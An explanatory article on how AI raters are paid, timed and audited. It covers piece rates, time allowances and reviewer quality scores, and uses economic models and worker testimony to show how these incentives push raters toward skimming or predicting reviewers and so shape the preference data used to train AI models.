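# How piece rates, speed targets and reviewer audits shape the judgments of AI raters

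## What do AI raters do, and how are they paid, timed and checked?

An AI rater is a person paid to judge, compare or correct the output of an AI system. Research papers also call raters annotators or labelers. Raters seldom work for the company that builds the system. Most work for an outsourcing firm, which the trade calls a vendor, or freelance through an online platform. Developers such as Google and Anthropic buy their judgments, using some to train models and others only to measure how well a product works.

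Developers want human judgments because many qualities of a good answer, such as clarity and tact, are hard to define with rules. Most people can still say which of two replies they prefer when they see them side by side. A developer can collect many thousands of these choices and train a model to write the kind of answer people choose. This helps only if raters base their choices on reading the answers, and how they are paid, timed and checked affects how closely it makes sense for them to read.

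### From the rater's screen to the trained model

A rater might see a prompt asking whether two common medicines are safe together, along with two answers. One is long, with headings and bullet points, and the other is three sentences. The rater reads both, perhaps looks up the medicines, and clicks on the better one. This produces a preference label, which is a record of the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. Doing the task properly might take ten minutes, but picking the answer that looks more thorough might take only twenty seconds, because the rater can judge by length and formatting. These are surface cues, features that anyone can see at a glance and that may have little to do with quality. The vendor may log how long the rater took, but the label has the same form in both cases.

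The developer then uses a large set of labels to train a reward model, a second model whose only job is to predict which answers raters would prefer. It gives every answer a score, r, and a standard formula (statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model) turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, using labels that record which answer won but not why.

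The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. No rater needs to look at these answers, and the reward model applies any habits in the raters' labels to prompts they never saw. Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for customers who want to adapt Gemini with their own data, describes a dataset that gives a preferred and a dispreferred response for each prompt. The model learns from these pairs to make preferred responses more likely.

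The leading developers still use human preferences in training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, workers on outside data platforms help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), its disclosure for the European Union, lists human-preference data among the data used in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google does not say there whether the preferences came from vendors' raters, its own staff or its users.

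### Ratings that train and ratings that measure

A rater may do the same task on screen for a different purpose. In its overview of the guidelines for Search raters, Google describes a "side-by-side" test in which a rater compares two sets of results, one from the current version of Search and one from a proposed improvement. The ratings help Google measure how well its systems are working, but they do not directly change where any page appears.

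In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported that Google had told GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, not to let raters of Google's AI answers skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note. Google responded in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems are working.

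That statement does not rule out raters affecting models. Google referred to algorithms, and "directly" leaves room for the usual indirect effect, in which ratings show that one version of a system is better than another and the company releases the better one. GlobalLogic's raters also do more than rate. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes the work of Ricardo Levario, one of the first "super raters" there, who often graded and rewrote AI responses or drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products. A rewritten answer can be used as training material even if the grade given with it is not.

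It is therefore hard for a rater at a Google vendor to tell whether a given rating will be used to train a model or to evaluate one. A careless rating becomes part of what the model learns to imitate or aim for if it is used in training, and it can lead the developer to keep the worse of two versions if it is used in evaluation.

### What outsiders know about the work

Vendors publish little about their terms, and many raters have signed non-disclosure agreements. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from unions, journalists and labor researchers who asked the workers. The main US source is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a joint project of the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each.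 The respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

The survey did not use a random sample. The organizers tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and a union had an interest in hearing from them. The respondents included content moderators and technical writers as well as raters. The survey is good evidence that a practice exists, but weak evidence of how common it is across the industry.

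### Pay

The simplest scheme is an hourly wage. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's generalist raters on Google products started at $16 an hour in 2025, while super raters, who usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity sample, the median wage was $15 an hour, based on 137 usable answers, and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. The median hourly wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, $21.00 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors, though only 21 contractors gave a wage.

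Those rates cover paid hours only. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. Over half were not paid for time spent on qualification tests. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with data workers, describes a British rater who started at $15 an hour on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which at his starting rate averages about $11.25 an hour.

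Under a piece rate, the rater earns a fixed sum per completed task. The clearest public account of how a company sets one is in a report from Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on basic labor standards. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) assessed Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise that gives data work to refugees and people in conflict zones, most of them in Syria. The company pays by the hour for live monitoring and by the piece for annotation. Its partner organizations run short trials with workers, take the average time per item, and set a price per item that matches an hourly floor. The floor was €4 when the research began in 2024 and rose to €5 in March 2025. If the trial average were three minutes, a €5 floor would give €0.25 an item. A worker who took four and a half minutes per item would earn €3.33 an hour, and one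 who took two minutes would earn €7.50. Even when the average is fair, a piece rate set this way pays slower workers less than the floor, whether they are slow because they are inexperienced or because they are careful.

The company's first audit of payments, in late 2024, showed that bank fees, currency conversion and taxes could cost workers in some places up to 40% of their expected earnings. The company has since barred partners from deducting more than 10% for bank, conversion and related fees. This was one of 14 changes it made during the assessment, after which it scored six out of ten.

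Alyanak and colleagues had only 19 survey replies and six interviews. Annotators at Humans in the Loop label data for uses such as medical imaging and farming, which is fairly different from comparing chatbot answers. The company also agreed to the scrutiny, so it is unlikely to represent the worst employers. But the location of its work is typical. Of 116 data-work outsourcers that the researchers mapped, 94% placed some or all of their work in the Global South, and 80% placed all of it there.

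A third arrangement looks like an hourly wage but works like a piece rate. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even when the video was three hours long. A worker who took ten minutes was credited for five. At $14 an hour, a wage other Telus workers reported, the task pays at most $1.17, and a worker who takes ten minutes earns $7 an hour. It is unclear from this account whether someone who finishes in three minutes is credited for five minutes or three. If the credit is five, the task has a flat price and working faster raises hourly earnings. If it is three, time over the limit is unpaid, but finishing early brings no extra pay for that task.

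Pay is much higher at the top of the market. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), the front page of a job board that collects openings from dozens of platforms, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 and a typical range of $35 to $150. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows how widely pay varies by platform. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, it put the median at $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Experts are sometimes paid by the task too. AITraining.jobs' *Accounting Professionals*, a listing from the platform Terac, offered $65 a task.

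These are advertised rates, so they don't show how many hours of work a recruit will get or how many of those hours will be unpaid. The $15 in the survey comes from people already doing mostly general work, while the $50 on the job board comes from openings that lean toward specialists, so the difference doesn't mean that pay tripled in a year and a half.

### Time

A time allowance is the number of minutes a task should take. Some vendors call it the average estimated time, or AET, and 69% of the AWU-CWA and TechEquity respondents had to meet one. More than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. Raters on hourly wages also have time allowances, and they are under pressure to be quick because they can lose their jobs if they work slowly. One contractor on Google projects described checking facts all day under close monitoring, with five minutes per task.

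Platforms can build time limits into their software. AlgorithmWatch found that Outlier records working time with an on-screen timer, which workers stop when they go to the toilet. A rater who reaches the limit can abandon the task or continue at a lower pay rate. Some projects have a second limit, after which the task pays nothing. One worker in North Carolina said that when the timer stopped, the system discarded all the work done so far.

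A former Outlier worker gave AWU-CWA and TechEquity a similar account of expiring tasks. One job was adversarial probing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. If the worker couldn't get the model to fail within two hours, that time was unpaid. Pay therefore depended partly on how robust the model was, as well as on the worker's speed.

### Checks

Raters could work fast by clicking at random, so vendors check the work. A second person, called a reviewer, may look over a finished task and accept it, correct it or mark it down. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described being marked down by a reviewer who had no such expertise, and then having to appeal. Vendors also mix ordinary tasks with gold items, which are tasks whose answers they have fixed in advance. Telus rates its workers every week on what one of them called quality control tasks. These sound like gold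 items, although he did not explain where the correct answers came from. A vendor can also give the same task to a second rater and see whether the two agree. Raters would seldom notice this, because the comparison happens after they submit.

Each method yields a quality score, which is how often a rater's answers match those of the reviewer, the gold items or the other raters. Vendors often call this score accuracy. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the firm expected 97%, and Fraizer gives the same figure for its content moderators.

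The score can raise or lower pay. In 2017 Leapforce, a vendor that supplied Search raters to Google, paid up to $17.40 an hour to "preferred agents" with excellent scores and $13.50 to everyone else, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Vendor Slashes Quality Raters Hours*. The top rate was 29% higher. More often, it seems, a low score threatens a rater's access to any work at all. Automated systems flag workers who miss a target, and the vendor may suspend them until they pass a new test. In the 2025 survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended (the published text also calls this "nearly a quarter"), and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension.

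Some suspensions follow from alleged rule breaches rather than low scores. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of community guidelines, had no formal way to appeal, and regained it only because a friendly manager intervened. Another, in India, told AlgorithmWatch that the platform closed his account for a policy breach and never paid the $20 to $30 he had earned comparing pairs of AI answers. When AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked whether employers had clearly stated the metrics for staying in good standing, 14% of respondents called them completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear.

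## How do piece rates and time limits change the care a rater takes?

A developer wants a rater to finish many tasks and judge each one carefully. The vendor's software counts finished tasks exactly, but care is much harder to observe because the label doesn't show it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of what happens when an employer pays for the part of the work it can count.

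### The multitask argument

Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that incentive pay affects what people work on as well as how hard they work. If a school district pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may drill basic skills and spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching writing. Earlier models treated incentive pay as a way to make people work harder that also made their income less certain.

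The model is easy to restate for a rater, who puts effort e₁ into speed and e₂ into care. The vendor pays a fixed sum β plus α for each unit of speed:

w = β + αe₁

Effort also has a personal cost, C, such as tiredness or boredom. The rater works faster until one more unit of speed would raise C by α. Care earns nothing extra, so the rater stops adding it once more would raise C. The resulting level of care can be above zero because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, so a rater on a fixed wage may still read closely.

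The trouble starts when speed and care compete. Someone hurrying through a queue finds it harder to stop and check a citation, and so gives up on care sooner. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, derive the size of the loss. For each extra unit of speed, the worker drops k units of care, where

k = C₁₂ / C₂₂

C₁₂ is how much extra speed raises the effort needed for a further unit of care, and C₂₂ is how quickly care becomes tiring when speed stays the same. If k is 0.3, a rater who works ten units faster takes three units less care.

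Holmstrom and Milgrom work out what the employer should pay in this situation. Leaving out their adjustment for risk, the best rate is

α = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of another unit of speed and B₂ the value of another unit of care. In words, the best piece rate is the value of the extra speed minus the value of the care it drives out. Suppose a unit of speed is worth $1 and a unit of care $2. The best rate is $0.40 when k is 0.3 and zero when k is 0.5. Above 0.5, the employer would do better to penalize speed. These numbers are invented, but a vendor that wanted to use the formula would need to know k and B₂, and it can't easily observe either.

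Under stronger assumptions, the best piece rate is always zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. They assume that the two kinds of effort are equally tiring and that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality, while a contractor on a fixed wage is willing to divide their time as the client asks.

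Raters probably don't fit this extreme case. A rater who skims will still often pick the better answer when the two are very unequal, so a careless label still has some value. Vendors also measure care to some extent through quality scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that manufacturers seldom used piece rates and that those who did often monitored quality closely. Their theory also gives vendors a reason to time raters, since it predicts that employers will rely more on performance pay when staff work at home. A vendor that pays remote raters by the hour risks paying for hours they didn't work.

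### What an extra minute costs the rater

A rater's effective wage is the pay for a task divided by the time it actually took. The Telus task that a worker described to AWU-CWA and TechEquity pays at most $1.17, which is five minutes' pay at $14 an hour. The table shows what a rater earns per hour at different speeds under this arrangement, under a plain hourly wage, and under a flat price per task.

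| Minutes spent | Plain hourly wage | Hourly wage, credit stops at 5 minutes | Flat $1.17 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14.00 | $14.00 | $35.00 |
| 5 | $14.00 | $14.00 | $14.00 |
| 10 | $14.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| 15 | $14.00 | $4.67 | $4.67 |

Capped credit and a flat price penalize a slow rater equally, but only the flat price rewards finishing early. The effect of capped credit therefore depends heavily on where the vendor sets the limit. If a task needs ten minutes and the vendor credits up to fifteen, a careful rater loses no pay.

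Where an expired task pays nothing, a rater with one minute left does best to submit whatever is on the screen.

All these figures apply only when another task is waiting, and often none is. When the queue is empty, saving five minutes on a task doesn't bring in another $1.17, so raters have less reason to rush. A rater with capped credit may even want to use the full allowance. Raters have more reason to rush when many of them draw on one pool of tasks, because whoever finishes first can take the next one. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that good work there "goes really quick".

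### Evidence from windshields, clocks and crowd work

The best-known field study of piece rates concerns Safelite, the largest installer of automobile glass in the United States. During 1994 and 1995, the company moved its installers in stages from an hourly wage to a piece rate that averaged $20 per unit, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) uses monthly records for 3,707 installers. Many had worked under both systems, so Lazear could compare the same people before and after the change.

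Output per worker rose by 36% after he allowed for the month and the year. That figure is a coefficient from a regression on the logarithm of output, and it converts to a rise of about 43%, close to the 44% in the version he published later. The same installer fitted 20% more glass than before and earned 9.6% more. Most of the remaining gain came from changes in the workforce, as the most productive installers became less likely to leave.

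Lazear accepted that piece rates can damage quality, but argued that Safelite's rules on repairs dealt with the problem. A badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and the company knows who fitted it. That installer had to replace it unpaid, and pay for the new glass, before taking another paying job. Safelite also had a system in which a randomly chosen colleague did the repair unpaid. Colleagues pressed installers who caused too many repairs to improve or resign.

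Hong and colleagues ran an experiment with 126 workers who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five firms in Fujian, China. Managers there couldn't trace bad work to the person who did it. In some periods the workers could earn a bonus for output, worth about 40% of base pay. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked each unit and recorded who had made it. During the bonus periods, output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate rose by 72.4%.

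The rise in defects came mainly from workers usually paid a flat hourly wage. They produced 29% more, and their defect rate nearly doubled. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant rise in defects. Hong and colleagues think these workers were producing close to their limit before the bonus. The experiment never put them on a flat wage, so it can't show how much the piece rate had already reduced their care.

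Other field studies give mixed results. Hong and colleagues list several in which paying for quantity left quality unchanged, and one in which workers on piece rates did better work than those on a flat wage. They suspect quality often held up because employers could see the quality of the work, and workers who expected to stay in the job knew that.

In 2009, researchers ran two online experiments that were closer to rating work, using Mechanical Turk tasks such as sorting images. People received a fixed sum per task and could stop when they chose. Those who were paid more did more tasks, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to do it better. The form of payment mattered more than the amount. Paying people only when they completed a set amount of work, known as a quota, produced better results for less money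 than an equivalent piece rate.

A vendor that only raises its pay per task may get more labels without getting better ones. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers paid under several schemes on a difficult real-world task, and found that financial incentives could make work faster but lower its quality. Bonuses tied directly to quality can work better. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested when they do.

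### How far this carries over to judging text

AI raters would probably do more of whatever pays, as installers, factory workers and people on Mechanical Turk all did. Safelite's safeguard is much harder to copy, because mistakes in rating text are harder to detect. A badly installed windshield breaks, and a set of images may have a correct order, but no customer calls to complain when a rater wrongly prefers the longer of two answers. On many prompts, two careful raters could disagree. Rating text is more like the work in the Fujian factories, where managers couldn't see who had cut corners.

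The closest case to rating in this literature is refereeing, in which academics judge papers submitted to a journal. Hong and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor, in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees who sent in their reports before a deadline. Referees became significantly faster, and their recommendations to the editor were as good as before. Their reports to the papers' authors, who aren't told the referees' names, became slightly shorter.

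This evidence in favor of paying for speed may not apply to raters. Referees have weeks to write a report, and a paper may sit on a desk for most of that time, so they can speed up by starting sooner. A rater who has only five minutes has no such delay to cut, so going faster means reading or checking less.

### What raters say about the clock

In September 2025 the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic employees working on Google's AI products. Casilli (2025) reprinted the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater said that about six months after she started, her time allowance fell from 30 minutes a task to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. The tighter limit made her doubt the quality of her work.

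Halving a rater's time limit can cut the time for checking by more than half, because the reading takes just as long. At 250 words a minute, reading two 500-word answers takes about four minutes. That leaves 26 minutes of a 30-minute limit for checking and deciding, 11 minutes of a 15-minute limit, and one minute of a five-minute limit. Documents that Google contract workers shared with Bloomberg in 2023 set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers, according to a passage quoted by OSnews.

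Rebecca Jackson-Artis joined GlobalLogic in the fall of 2024 and had less than a week of training. She told the Guardian that her managers at first said not to worry about time, because quality mattered more than quantity. Within days they were asking why she had spent an hour on one task. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not to worry about what she was putting out. One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she had no expertise in the subject. GlobalLogic declined to comment for the Guardian's article.

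GlobalLogic's raters earn an hourly wage, so finishing a task sooner doesn't directly earn them more, and α in the multitask formula looks like zero. But Lazear observed that an hourly wage with a minimum standard is also a kind of performance pay, because workers must meet the standard to keep the job. GlobalLogic was laying off raters throughout the months before the Guardian's report. In an interview with AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a contractor from Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, called the time allowance "the almighty driver", especially given the layoffs, and said raters didn't know whether they were in the middle of the pack or ahead of it. If raters believe the slowest will be laid off first, each has a reason to beat the others' times, even when the official allowance is long enough.

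Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of rating projects for Google told staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the firm hadn't yet won the project. So vendors sometimes pressure raters to work faster while still competing for a contract.

In the union survey, more than 60% of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time allowance was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping a task keeps a rater from submitting a bad label, but raters probably skip long or difficult prompts most often, so those prompts may go to the raters most willing to guess.

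None of this testimony includes error rates from before and after a timer changed, so it can't show how much the tighter limits reduced accuracy.

### The shortcuts

The simplest shortcut is to skim, and a rater who can't read everything has to rely on surface cues. With five minutes for a three-hour YouTube video, the Telus worker could watch less than 3% of it at normal speed. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about projects with a five-minute average for reading an essay, grading it and writing feedback.

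A rater may also check only what is easy to check. Confirming a date or opening a link takes seconds, while following a legal argument or working through a drug interaction may take most of an hour. If raters check only the easy facts, an answer that gets ten of them right but makes one serious mistake in its reasoning will get a high rating.

Raters sometimes check answers only partially because they were instructed to, as when Google told GlobalLogic's raters to stop skipping specialist prompts. A senior rater told the Guardian that he had recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he knew nothing about. More time might have helped him look things up, but his lack of expertise was clearly a problem too.

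The newest shortcut is to give the task to a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts, then used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The study took place within a year of ChatGPT's release, and the task was writing, where a chatbot can save a lot of effort. Raters who choose between two answers have less typing to avoid, but they also produce no text for a classifier to examine. The 2023 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many preference raters use chatbots now.

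If raters do pass comparisons to a chatbot, the labels will record its preferences instead of theirs. The two can differ greatly. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested preferences on 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before it answers. Seven human annotators gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning models' stories. A set of language models acting as judges preferred them in 98.3% of pairs, and their scores partly followed sentence length. Raters who all used the same chatbot might agree closely with one another, but the developer would learn little about what people like.

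### Fast raters are not always careless

A rater may be quick because they are good at the job. Someone who knows tax law can spot a wrong answer about deductions faster than someone who has to look it up. Piece rates helped Safelite keep its most productive installers, and they could attract expert raters. They could also attract people who don't mind guessing, and the vendor will struggle to tell the two groups apart if it looks only at speed.

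In the story comparisons, the fastest annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair, while the slowest took 418. A pair contained two stories of roughly 500 words each and required six judgments. To read both stories in full in 108 seconds, an annotator would have to read more than 550 words a minute, which would leave no time for the judgments.

They kept this annotator's data, arguing that the annotator was an English major and professional reader who had worked at a steady pace throughout. They also recalculated the results with each annotator left out in turn. Removing the fastest annotator changed the results by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the question, while removing some of the slower ones changed them by up to 4.1 points.

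The recalculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human votes were close to an even split. Someone who flipped a coin for every pair would have changed the overall preference by only about 0.9 points. An annotator who skimmed every story could also have kept a steady pace. The annotator's experience as a reader is the better reason to trust the data, though it doesn't prove that they read every story closely.

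The study paid each annotator $100 for 60 pairs, in effect a piece rate of $1.67 a pair. The fastest annotator averaged 131 seconds a pair, so the judging took a little over two hours and paid about $46 an hour. At 418 seconds a pair, it would have taken seven hours and paid about $14 an hour. All seven annotators could have earned more per hour by rushing, but none averaged less than two minutes a pair. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will take some care without being paid for it, at least when they like the work. These annotators probably did, since the researchers chose them from 70 applicants partly for their interest in the research and their experience of reviewing short stories.

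## Why does scoring raters against a reviewer reward predicting the reviewer?

A quality score is meant to reward the care that a piece rate does not. If a reviewer checks the work and the result affects pay or access to tasks, a rater who skims should lose money. But the vendor records only whether the rater and the reviewer agreed, and a rater can reach agreement either by judging the answers well or by predicting what the reviewer will say.

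### The best choice for a rater who wants to pass

Suppose a rater has to choose between answers A and B, and passes the check if the reviewer makes the same choice. The rater thinks A is better with probability p. Let a be the chance that the reviewer picks A when A really is better, and b the chance that the reviewer picks A when B is better. Then

P(reviewer picks A) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A rater who cares only about passing should choose A when this probability is above 50% and B when it is below. The rater's own opinion, p, matters only because it helps predict the reviewer's verdict. Everything the rater knows about the reviewer goes into a and b, including the reviewer's habits and how they apply to this pair.

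Suppose a rater has read both answers and is 70% sure that A is better. B is longer, and this reviewer picks the longer answer 80% of the time, whatever its quality. The reviewer therefore picks A 20% of the time whether or not it is better, so the rater's opinion of the answers has no bearing on which choice is likely to match. A rater who honestly chooses A passes 20% of the time, while one who predicts the reviewer and chooses B passes 80% of the time.

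Now suppose the reviewer reads carefully and is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is better. The chance that the reviewer picks A is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

A rater who chooses A passes 66% of the time, and one who chooses B passes 34%, so A, the honest choice, is also the best prediction. The rater doesn't need to study the reviewer's habits, because reading carefully is the best way to predict what a careful reviewer will choose.

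The reviewer's habits also affect whether reading is worth a rater's time. With the careful reviewer, a rater who picks at random passes half the time, and one who reads until 70% sure passes 66% of the time. With the reviewer who goes by length, a rater can pass 80% of the time by judging length at a glance, and ten minutes of checking doesn't raise that rate, so an audit meant to make raters read can discourage them from reading.

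Most real reviewers probably fall between these two. The table shows how often an honest choice of A passes with each reviewer, including one who reads carefully half the time and otherwise judges by length.

| How sure the rater is that A is better | Reviewer reads carefully | Reviewer reads half the time | Reviewer goes by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 70% | 66% | 43% | 20% |
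| 95% | 86% | 53% | 20% |

Where the figure is below 50%, choosing B would pass more often. With the half-careful reviewer, the honest choice, A, is more likely to pass than B when the rater is almost certain, but not when the rater is 70% sure. At 70%, the reviewer would have to read carefully about 65% of the time before A became more likely to pass.

The same arithmetic applies to a rater who doesn't know which kind of reviewer is checking. Suppose the rater is 80% confident that the reviewer always reads carefully, and thinks the reviewer otherwise goes by length. The rater honestly chooses A, and the reviewer marks it wrong. A careful reviewer would do that 34% of the time and one who goes by length 80% of the time, so the rater's confidence should fall to 63%, below the 65% needed for an honest choice to give the better expected score. After a single rejection that a careful reviewer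 could easily have given, the rater would score better on the next pair like this one by picking the longer answer.

This assumes that raters care only about passing. The previous section's evidence suggests that many want to do the job well. Some will record an honest opinion and accept the loss.

### When the reviewer knows less than the rater

An inaccurate reviewer doesn't necessarily reward raters for predicting the reviewer's choice over giving their own. If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time but errs equally often in both directions, a rater who is 95% sure of A still does best to choose A, which passes 59% of the time. Tossing a coin would pass 50% of the time, so the rater's expertise adds only nine percentage points.

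The incentive reverses when the rater can tell which way the reviewer will err. For example, answer B might be fluent but contain a mistake that only a specialist would notice. A specialist rater is 95% sure that A is better, but expects the reviewer to miss the mistake and pick B 70% of the time. Honestly choosing A would then pass about 30% of the time, while choosing B would pass about 70% of the time. The specialist's extra knowledge improves their score only by helping them predict the reviewer's mistakes.

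The former Outlier worker who told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a non-expert had marked down their work in business described a similar problem. The worker could appeal, but appeals took staff time. According to the worker, managers often discouraged them, calling the score "a numbers game" and advising people to raise their average by doing more good tasks. A rater who has passed 19 of 20 checks has a score of 95%. Fourteen more passes in a row would raise it to 97%, but the disputed mark would stay on the record.

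The arithmetic behind that advice is right, but the advice leaves any mistake by the reviewer uncorrected and gives the worker a reason to choose whatever will pass next time. This is one person's account of the dispute, and the reviewer may have marked the response down for something other than its business content. The worker also said that the projects were subjective, although the company liked to call them objective.

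### When the guidelines are vague or keep changing

Clear written guidelines help honest raters because the reviewer works from the same text. A rater who applies the guidelines correctly can expect to match the reviewer's judgment without knowing who the reviewer is. If the guidelines don't settle a case, the rater has to guess how the reviewer will decide it.

In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 86% of respondents called the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. Those metrics include speed as well as quality, so the figure doesn't measure how many were unsure how to judge an answer. Some comments, though, were specifically about quality checks. One person who had worked on several platforms said workers often didn't know why a task had been rejected, and asked how anyone could improve that way.

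A rater who sees the reviewer's verdicts but not the reasons will look for a pattern, and may settle on length or tone because those are easy to spot. If the vendor hides the verdicts too, the rater can't learn one reviewer's habits and can only guess what a typical reviewer would think.

In an experiment reported in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), annotators with clear rules were 85.6% accurate, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with only general standards. A bonus for accuracy made a difference of only about two percentage points. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether annotators with vaguer instructions tried to guess what the researchers wanted or just made more mistakes. It does suggest that a vendor can't make up for poor guidelines by paying for correct answers.

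Guidelines can also be clear but out of date. A GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian, in the article that Casilli reprinted, that the rules changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. For example, her colleague Rachael Sawyer said that the model at one time could not produce racial slurs at all, but that from February 2025 it could repeat a slur the user had typed, though not introduce one. Raters received new written guidelines in April. Google told the newspaper that its policies on hate speech had not changed.

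If Sawyer's dates are right, raters could have spent weeks unsure whether a reviewer would treat a repeated slur as a violation. To pass, they would have needed to know which rule the reviewer was using that week, and their own view of whether the answer was harmful would have been little help.

Clients sometimes add requirements after the work is done. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), an interview study of data annotators, describes a client who rejected a batch of labeled images because the annotators hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guideline hadn't mentioned. Knowing the client's tastes might have helped an annotator pass when following the instructions perfectly wasn't enough. The annotators took the blame for low accuracy in such cases, although they had no control over the cause.

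### When the rater cannot judge the task

If a rater has no idea which answer is better, p is 50%, and an honest guess passes half the time with any reviewer who is equally likely to err in either direction. If the rater knows that longer answers win 60% of reviews, choosing the longer one passes 60% of the time. The rater has no opinion to suppress, but the label still records a guess about the reviewer.

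The simplest remedy is to let raters pass such tasks to someone else, as Google's contractors once could. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes the old rule, which told raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to skip the task. In December 2024, Google withdrew that option and told raters to rate what they understood and add a note.

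According to Engadget, raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and they hadn't signed the required consent form. One contractor objected that they had thought skipping was meant to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified. A Google spokesperson replied that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only the parts they understood. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can still tell whether a chemistry answer is badly formatted.

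That defense is reasonable if raters score each quality separately and leave accuracy blank. It is weaker if they must also give an overall verdict, since a well-formatted answer with a serious error may win. The note would help if Google used it to set those ratings aside, but Google's public statement didn't mention this. The senior rater who had to check answers on astrophysics was also doing more than rating the parts he understood.

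### When a mismatch costs more than a match earns

Heavier penalties don't change which of two answers is more likely to pass, but they make honesty more expensive. Let g be what the rater gains from a match and L what the rater loses from a mismatch. With the reviewer who picks the longer answer 80% of the time, choosing honestly costs the rater, on average,

(0.8 − 0.2) × (g + L)

If matching the reviewer earns a ten-cent bonus and a mismatch costs nothing, a rater who records an honest opinion instead of predicting the reviewer's gives up an average of six cents a task. If a mismatch also costs 90 cents, the rater gives up an average of 60 cents. Someone who would readily give up six cents to record an honest opinion may not be willing to give up 60.

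The loss can be far larger when a low score leads to an unpaid suspension. A rater close to the cut-off has more to fear from the next mismatch than one well above it, so the pressure to predict the reviewer is probably strongest on raters who have just failed a few checks.

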